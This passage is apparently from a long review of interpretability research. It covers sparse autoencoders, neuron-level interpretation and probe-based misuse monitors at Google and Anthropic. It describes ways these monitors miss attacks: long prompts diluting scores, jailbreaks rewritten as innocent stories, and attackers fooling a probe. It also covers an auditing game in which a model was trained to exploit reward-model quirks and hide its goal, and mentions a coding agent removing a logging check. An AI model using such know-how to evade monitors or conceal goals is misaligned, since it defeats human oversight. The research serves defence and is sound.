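Larger SAEs make smaller errors, but DeepMind's team doubts that adding features will be enough. The team pictures networks as having a long tail of messy rules, which would explain the doubt. A rule that matters in one text out of a million barely affects the SAE's training objective, and there may always be more such rules. Researchers can also lower the error by letting more features be active at once, but then each explanation gets longer. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that larger SAEs do poorly on mostly the same texts as smaller ones, which suggests that size isn't the only problem. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah raising the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable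 dark matter".

All of this is about SAEs, so it is weaker evidence about methods that split a network up differently, such as parameter decomposition, or don't split it up at all.

### Self-repair

Researchers often judge a component's importance by deleting it, but this is unreliable because other components can compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a few attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers deleted all of those heads at once, the model's margin in favour of the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little took over.

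The size of the repair is the difference between what a component contributes directly and what the model loses without it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta_{\text{direct}} - \Delta_{\text{total}}$$

If a head adds 2.0 to the score of "Mary" but deleting the head lowers the score by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5.

Self-repair, in which a network compensates for a deleted component, occurs even in models trained without dropout, as McGrath and colleagues found in 2023. Dropout had been a suspected cause because it switches off parts of a network at random during training, which encourages backups to form. Rushing and Nanda showed in 2024 that self-repair is common, incomplete and noisy. They traced part of it to the rescaling step before the model's output, which involves no backup circuit. Deleting a component usually shrinks the vector that reaches this step, and rescaling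 then enlarges whatever is left.

Self-repair makes a complete explanation harder to produce. The explanation has to cover components that do nothing until others fail, and deleting one component at a time won't find them. Deleting every possible combination isn't feasible, since 30 heads already give more than a billion combinations.

### Cammarata's return to neurons

Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the field had abandoned neurons because it misread its early evidence. Cammarata helped produce that evidence with Olah before joining Goodfire, and calls the new view a working hypothesis.

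The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a V-shape detector. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face.

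After years of looking at the same images, Cammarata saw the pattern within seconds. That could mean the answer was obvious, or that people can quickly find an explanation for any mixture of images. The pool table and the dobermann are better evidence than his insight, because a neuron for animal faces and cars should have responded more to the dobermann, and this one responded more to the pool table. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

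Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

This account replaces superposition with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, in a frontier model, responded to "pr" but also to scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. The addresses turned out to be encoded text containing "pr" words.

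When researchers first studied the image model InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, which engineers had designed to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. In the retrained model, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the small ones covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. The small versions should have had the most mixing if networks mix unrelated things when they run out of room.

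This is good evidence that superposition isn't needed to explain InceptionV1's late layers. But Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers and found curve detectors that nobody had seen by looking at single neurons, including some that filled gaps in the known set. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Cammarata's explanation, that the architecture caused the later layers to overflow, doesn't obviously account for these early-layer results.

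In 2022 Anthropic changed the function that its models' neurons apply to their inputs, and more of the neurons became interpretable. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* notes that the change may also have made some of the remaining features even harder to interpret. So even if a large share of a model's neurons are interpretable, much of its structure may still be hidden.

A network can have superposition even if each of its neurons has exactly one meaning. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition concerns the whole activation space, not just single neurons. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons that all write to a shared vector of 1,600 numbers, so their outputs have to overlap in that vector.

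### Why 90% is not comparable with 1.7%

Cammarata's essay includes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. It estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two sets of figures measure different things, although some of the excitement about the essay came from comparing them.

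OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the older method. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, and the researchers scored it by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. That figure is low partly because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did.

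The 2026 audit uses an easier test than the 2023 one. Qwen's "Titanic" neuron responds strongly to the ship and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor can reasonably say that it has one main function. But the explanation "mentions of the Titanic" doesn't predict the response to steam engines, so it might fail the 2023 test. Cammarata says that the percentage depends on how weak an activation one still considers and on what one counts as a single thing, and warns against relying on the exact number.

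The unit is different too. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input $x$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

$g$ and $u$ are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. Because $u\cdot x$ can have either sign, the neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. These are its two poles. If the audit counts poles, a neuron with one function at the positive pole and an unrelated function at the negative pole counts as two clean units.

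A fairer comparison uses the same model. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, and Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so it can't explain the gap between this figure and OpenAI's 1.7%. Better tools and a looser criterion could both explain it, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The criterion clearly matters a lot, because in Anthropic's 2022 work, a year before OpenAI's result, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of neurons in ordinary models.

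Nanda thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Nanda calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Gao's programme would gain more than most from readable neurons, but Evžen Wybitul, describing the reaction online, counted Gao among the interpretability researchers who called the essay "fine" while people at OpenAI who work on other things celebrated it.

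### Testing the descriptions

In October, Christopher Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). On 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, provided the measurements that the essay had lacked.

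They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the MLP neurons run on each token. To test how much weak activations matter, they first deleted the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range. This helps Cammarata's case, since the strong activations are also the ones people can describe best.

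Whether 2.9% is small depends on the purpose. At a loss of 2.0, it is about the gap Greenblatt thought could separate GPT-3.5 from GPT-4. An explanation that ignores weak activations starts with that gap, before anyone has described any neurons.

Next, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Others had a few modes. For example, a "Colorado" neuron had a rare "tornado" mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

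Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom contains what a particular neuron responds to. In a more impressive test, the agents used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

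The hardest test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. The predicted values undid 73% as much of the damage from deleting the neuron as perfect predictions could. For example, if deletion raised the loss by 0.10 and perfect predictions could recover 0.08 of that, the description would recover about 0.06. The 73% applies only to strong activations. A neuron has no reconstruction error because it is part of the network, but replacing it with a description reintroduces error.

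A neuron that fires on many different texts may still contribute the same thing to the model's answer each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Together with Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons are as sparse as SAE features, the result makes neurons look like a reasonable place to start when studying an existing model.

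All these results also depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) would like to see the same tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers should want this more than a marginal improvement on ordinary text, because unexpected behaviour is more likely on unusual inputs.

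### Labels and combinations

Suppose researchers had a correct label for every neuron in the coding agent that dropped the logging check. One neuron responds to code that records an agent's actions, and another to requests for speed. Neither label is alarming, and whether the two neurons together lead the model to remove the check depends on how later neurons respond to the sum of earlier components' outputs. Many small contributions from neurons whose labels seem irrelevant can outweigh the contribution from the one that looks relevant. The labels also leave out the attention heads, which control what information reaches each position.

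Nanda makes the same point with a hypothetical example. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, so understanding each neuron separately can't guarantee a complete understanding of the network. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. Most pairs presumably do nothing interesting together, but labeling neurons individually doesn't show which ones do.

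Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Hilton's is about mechanisms and Cammarata's is about labels.

Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates as it does in a crossword. Each neuron's connections limit what its neighbours could be doing, so the work should get easier as researchers fill in more of the network. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Cammarata thinks it may be easier to map a whole network than to find a vague concept such as deception among unlabelled neurons. This could work if important combinations of neurons usually have their own neuron in a later layer, since labelling that neuron would reveal the combination.

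Shone and Dunlap's work on facts gives this some support. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Facts are an easy case, though, because the researchers know what the fact is and can check whether the neurons are relevant to it, which they couldn't do for an unknown plan. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question.

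### A test with 432 parameters

ARC, Hilton's organisation, has a much stricter idea of explanation. *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director, describes its aim as finding mechanistic explanations of networks' behaviour and using them to detect and address misalignment. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a set of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC thought it more or less fully understood one with 32 parameters, but it had not managed this for one with 432, despite substantial effort.

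The larger of these two networks reads ten numbers, one at a time, and must output the position of the second-largest. Its memory holds 16 values. It has 432 weights, few enough to print on one page: 16 for reading a number into memory, 256 for updating the memory, and 160 for scoring the ten positions.

For ARC, explaining such a network means being able to work out how accurate it is from its weights. The obvious alternative is to run it on $n$ random inputs and count the correct answers, which gives an estimate with a typical error of

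$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy. If the network is right 95% of the time, 10,000 runs pin this down to about 0.2 percentage points. A good explanation should beat that for the same amount of computation. Labels for the 16 memory values wouldn't be enough, because the estimate depends on how the values interact over ten steps.

The standard is strict, but it fits the safety problem. Random testing will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, but someone who could calculate a network's behaviour from its weights might find it.

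AlgZoo is evidence against the view that full understanding of a frontier model is close. Its implications for the distant future are less clear. A network with 16 memory values has to use each of them for several things, and if Cammarata is right that larger networks have more specialised neurons, a tiny one may be unusually hard to understand for its size. But ARC's difficulty was with interactions, and a frontier model has vastly more of them. A field that can completely explain a model with billions of parameters should probably find one with 432 easy.

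### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would combine tests that researchers have so far run separately. They would describe every neuron and attention head in an ordinary dense model of about GPT-2's size, then replace them all at once with predictions from the descriptions. Researchers can't infer the result from the companion paper's 73%, because errors that are tolerable in one neuron could build up across hundreds of thousands. They would then score the result by training compute, include the odd texts that testingthewaters lists, and let an adversary delete combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts, so that self-repair couldn't hide a mistake.

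A score of around 90% would nearly show that a large network can be understood almost completely, if researchers could repeat it on a model ten times larger without ten times the human effort. Showing that this is impossible is harder, because someone can always propose another method. The best evidence would be a score that stopped rising while the effort kept growing, as DeepMind's team believes has happened with SAEs.

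If a large network could be understood almost completely, the pragmatic camp's plans would change most. DeepMind would have reason to add full auditing to its list of theories of change, and researchers who now investigate single incidents could search the whole model for the same mechanism. Ambitious researchers would spend less time looking for the right units and more time cataloguing what those units do, probably with AI agents doing most of the work. Goodfire labels what a training example teaches, and it could check those labels against an independent account of the network. Sceptics would have to drop the claim that interpretability cannot work, but they could still argue that it will come too late or that governance needs people more.

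If large networks can't be understood almost completely, DeepMind's programme would hardly change, since it already assumes this. Interventions such as CAFT would also still work, because they need only a few reliable directions. Gao and others who aim for near-complete understanding would have to settle for complete explanations of narrow parts of a model's behaviour, such as the proposed bridge between a sparse model and a frontier model on inputs that involve deception. Researchers who follow their curiosity might look for regularities at a coarser level.

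The evidence so far suggests that most neurons can be interpreted on ordinary text, but that their combined effects are mostly unexplained. If so, the next thing to study is the connections between neurons. More neuron labels would still help people search a model for something specific. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. But more labels wouldn't help much in ruling out such behaviours.

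## Do methods that use a model's internals beat simpler ones?

The pragmatic camp accepts partial understanding as long as the resulting tools beat simpler methods, such as prompting the model, reading its outputs or training an ordinary classifier. In the many comparisons researchers have now made, sparse autoencoders mostly did worse than the simpler methods. Probes, which are much simpler than sparse autoencoders, did well enough that Google uses them in Gemini and Anthropic has tested them on Claude's real traffic.

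### What people hoped SAEs would do

A perfect SAE would turn any activation vector into a short, readable list of facts, such as that the request mentions chemistry, the user seems anxious, or the model is about to refuse. The strongest hope was that these would be the concepts the model itself computes with. Debugging, auditing and monitoring would then become easier, which is why so many researchers worked on SAEs.

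Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare an SAE with, so researchers measured how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations and how many features it uses per token (L0). A new design counted as progress if it made smaller errors at the same L0. Researchers published at least eight designs between October 2023 and December 2024.

Measures of readability could mislead too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe an extreme case in which an SAE has 100,000 features. Of these, 4,000 copy the activation vector in unreadable form, and each of the others detects one specific pair of adjacent words. 96% of the features are then readable, but the unreadable ones do all the reconstruction. The researchers recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

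### Three tests on tasks

In March 2025 the same team reported testing SAEs on the task of detecting harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training data. It reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already let people do something new. It expected SAEs to do well at this task because a probe that can use only a few readable features has less chance to pick up accidental patterns.

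The model was Gemma 2 9B. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous question. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others, which included jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe). An ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A probe on the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

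Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructed activations, the AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The team also came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should have won, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. And because the linear probe was nearly perfect, SAEs had almost no room to beat it.

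In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page. They measured whether a researcher who picks the best method for each task on validation data would do better with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of clean data, the researcher would pick an SAE probe for 14 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without that option. SAEs also gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce, mislabelled or mostly had the same answer.

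They did no better when the test data differed from the training data. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The results depended heavily on the choice of baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token of each text beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could use every token, the figure rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token, through a better design. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

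Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the eight SAE designs. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, so designers who lowered L0 made their SAEs less useful for probing.

The third test covered steering as well as detection. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs. For steering, the researchers gave the model an ordinary instruction and tried to make it work the concept into its answer. Another model then graded the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

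$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer gets 0 overall if it scores 0 on any of the three, as when it discusses the Golden Gate Bridge but doesn't address the question.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
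| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAEs scored poorly at detection mostly because their features were badly labelled. When Wu and colleagues used examples instead of the labels to find the best feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But simply counting which words appear scored 0.914, so the detection test wasn't very demanding. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer, so a direction that detects a concept doesn't always control it.

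Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. When they used supervision to select and label the features, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA. This is a large improvement, but LoRA was itself well behind prompting in the original AxBench results. They also found that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering.

### DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs because researchers had so much trouble finding tasks on which SAEs beat the alternatives. If SAEs were a big step forward, they reasoned, such tasks should have been easier to find. No single failure persuaded them, since any one task might suit SAEs badly. They kept SAEs as one tool among many but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

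The four-step chain broke between the research result (smaller errors at the same L0) and the tool. The decision seems right for research that aims to improve those two numbers. The test results are a weaker argument against SAEs in general, because the researchers knew which concept they wanted in all three tests, and that gives an advantage to methods that learn from labelled examples.

### Finding things nobody had named

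SAEs can find features that researchers didn't know to look for. While building their dataset, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and other accidental differences before running their tests. The fixes also helped the linear probe, which performed best in those tests. They aren't sure they would have noticed the problem without SAEs.

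Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a feature that seemed to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's was mostly responding to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Another feature repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The combined vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels, and on those sentences the feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe.

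But the researchers also found both problems with an ordinary probe. They exposed the punctuation error by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. This makes the SAE results less impressive, although the simpler method still involved interpreting activations. The SAEs had a practical advantage because someone had already labelled their features.

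Google DeepMind points to two further uses of SAEs. Jiang and colleagues ran answers from Grok-4 and other leading models through an open model, compared the SAE features, and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. The HypotheSAEs method uses SAE features to suggest how one group of texts differs from another. Both approaches analyse text without needing access to the model that wrote it.

The obvious simpler method is to have a language model read the same text. DeepMind's team did this with transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training and found unusual displays of emotion and signs that Gemini recognised tests. For a fair comparison, researchers would give both methods the same transcripts and the same budget, then count how many of each method's findings hold up in a follow-up experiment.

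### Why a probe costs almost nothing to run

A probe reuses the guarded model's activations, while a separate classifier has to process the conversation from the beginning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

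An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons. The best probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Retraining only the model's last layer gave a detector about as good as a classifier a quarter of the model's size. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and about 2,500 came from people who were trying to break other systems. Nobody had attacked the probes directly, and they might do worse if someone did.

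### Long inputs and false alarms

That study also showed that a probe's accuracy depends on how it combines its scores for individual tokens. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose a prompt contains 200 harmful tokens that score 10 each, while every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, so the probe catches the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it. Taking the highest score instead fixes this but makes false alarms more likely, since a long harmless text gives the probe many more chances to produce one high score by accident.

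Google DeepMind ran into both problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained on short prompts and tested on long ones made by adding whole code repositories to short requests. Training directly on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. Their preferred design takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

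$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is that token's learned weight. The weighting makes a single unusual token less likely to trigger an alarm and keeps harmless text elsewhere from diluting a harmful passage's score.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Newly disguised attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
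|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Preferred probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and blocked customers complain. The preferred probe had a slightly higher overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. When Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combined error was lower than that of either alone, though the uncertainty in these results was wide enough that the ranking could change.

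The preferred probe was weakest on disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten harmful requests as innocent-looking stories. It missed twice as many of these as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their work still informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, where it is worthwhile to stop casual misuse with almost no extra computation.

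### Anthropic's test on real traffic

In Anthropic's 2026 system, a linear probe monitors every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two, with slightly more weight on the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. The whole system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, so at most 0.05% were flagged wrongly.

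The previous system refused 0.073%, and a version with two ordinary classifiers in sequence refused 0.036%. So the probe's contribution was to cut computation to about an eighth of what the two-classifier version needed, not to reduce refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the added computation is roughly 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4.

People hired to break the system spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. At the rate for the two-classifier version, they would have found between one and two. This suggests that the large savings didn't make the system much easier to break, but it doesn't show that the probe made it harder.

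There is better evidence that probes add information. On about 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks, a probe combined with one classifier caught more attacks than two classifiers together, because the probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes. The researchers chose the best weighting on the same conversations they tested it on, but equal weights did nearly as well. Anthropic says attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output, though Google's results with disguised attacks are a reason for caution about that claim.

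### A worked example

When a probe passes suspicious requests to a more careful reviewer, the cost of the whole system, as a share of what it costs to answer a request, is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the probe, $c_2$ is the cost of the reviewer, and $f$ is the fraction of requests that the probe passes on.

All the figures in this example are invented. Of a million requests, 100 are harmful. Running either probe takes 0.1% as much compute as answering a request, and running the reviewer, a separate AI model, takes 25%. The reviewer catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. The strict probe catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, as in the earlier example of a monitoring probe. The lenient probe has a lower threshold, so it catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones.

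| System | Requests reviewed | Added cost | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict probe alone | 0 | 0.1% | 90 | 9,999 |
| Reviewer alone | 1,000,000 | 25% | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Strict probe, then reviewer | 10,089 | 0.35% | about 86 | about 50 |
| Lenient probe, then reviewer | 100,089 | 2.6% | about 94 | about 500 |

With the lenient probe, the company stops almost as many harmful requests as it would by reviewing everything, at about a tenth of the cost, and wrongly blocks a tenth as many customers. The strict probe lowers the cost further but lets more attacks through.

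The calculation assumes that the probe and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. If the harmless requests that trigger the probe also tend to look harmful to the reviewer, the reviewer will block more of them than the calculation predicts. An attacker could also focus on fooling the probe, because the reviewer never receives requests that the probe lets through.

### Concept vectors

Many of these results concern a single kind of misuse, but Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues extracted directions for hundreds of concepts in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025; published in *Science* in February 2026). They studied language models, models that also process images, and reasoning models. The directions often carried over between human languages, and the researchers could combine them to steer towards several concepts at once.

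They report that detectors built on these directions found hallucinations and toxic text more accurately than models that judged the output. Steering also improved some abilities more than prompting did. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't.

AxBench seems to show the opposite, since prompting beat every steering method it tested. The two studies used different concepts, models and ways of finding directions, so both can be right. Beaglehole and colleagues found that newer and larger models are easier to steer. But in AxBench, prompting improved greatly from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion one, and the best steering method didn't. Steering may get better as models grow and still fall further behind prompting, at least for concepts that are easy to ask for in words.

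### Access without understanding

Almost all the evidence for probes shows that a model's internals are useful, but little of it bears on whether *understanding* them is. The Gemini team trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that made the fewest errors on validation data. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, produced one of the best designs. Neither step required anyone to know what the probes responded to. In the DeepMind team's own two-by-two table, a probe used only as an alarm falls outside mechanistic interpretability.

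Researchers could settle whether internals are useful for monitoring by comparing a probe with a classifier that reads only the text. Both would get the same labelled examples and the same computing power per request, and attackers would spend equally long trying to beat each. The probe almost certainly does better when computing power is scarce, because it reuses computation that a large model has already done. With plenty of computing power, a good text classifier can match or slightly beat the probe, and a combination may do best. Researchers have not yet run a test in which attackers put equal effort into beating both.

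Testing the value of understanding a model requires a different comparison, in which two teams get the same internal activations, examples and computing power. One team would also get explanations, such as labelled features or a circuit, while the other could only tune its detectors. Researchers would then test both teams' detectors on new languages and new kinds of attack, and ask each team to predict where its detector would fail. In Hullman's terms, the difference between the teams' results would be the value of the explanations.

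In a small experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model read descriptions of the eight SAE features in each of three probes and rank them by relevance to the task. Dropping the less relevant features improved two of the probes on altered test data, by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were much smaller than the losses the altered data had caused. Understanding the features was more helpful for diagnosing failures. By testing the "living room" feature on translations into 15 languages, they could explain why the probe that relied on it had failed in French.

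A full version of the experiment would have to begin before anyone cleans the data. Smith and colleagues' most useful finding was that question marks revealed which requests were harmless. They used this to repair the dataset, and the benefit appeared in the linear probe's score in the final comparison.

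## Can interpretability reveal hidden goals and deception?

Developers can train a probe to detect misuse because they have thousands of examples of harmful requests. Auditors looking for a hidden goal have no such examples. They don't know what the goal is, and the model may be trying to conceal it.

Dario Amodei expects interpretability to find hidden goals eventually. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares questioning a model about deception to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is obviously unreliable. He wants a "brain scan" that would probably catch many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat any problems they found, and scan it again. Amodei bet on a reliable version within five to ten years, and Anthropic also set a nearer goal, that interpretability should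 "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The hurry came from Amodei's forecast that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

Nanda replied in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda used to accept the argument that a deceptive model can fake its answers much more easily than its internal processing, but now thinks interpretability also falls short of the standard this argument sets for behavioural tests. Because of superposition and the errors in current tools, researchers can't draw very confident conclusions even about a model that hides nothing. Without a breakthrough, Nanda doesn't expect either approach to be highly reliable for AI far more intelligent than people, where high reliability means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several layers of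 defence, because its mistakes should differ from those of other methods, but would probably start with monitoring a model's written reasoning.

The two positions are closer than Nanda's title suggests, because a method could detect most problems and still miss one that a capable deceiver has hidden.

### The 2025 auditing game

Amodei's evidence included an exercise in which one group planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Marks and colleagues ran this auditing game at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 quirks that reward models (systems that score a model's answers during training) supposedly favour. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these quirks and conceal why. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and asked for tips. Four teams investigated without knowing the model's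 hidden goal, and three found it.

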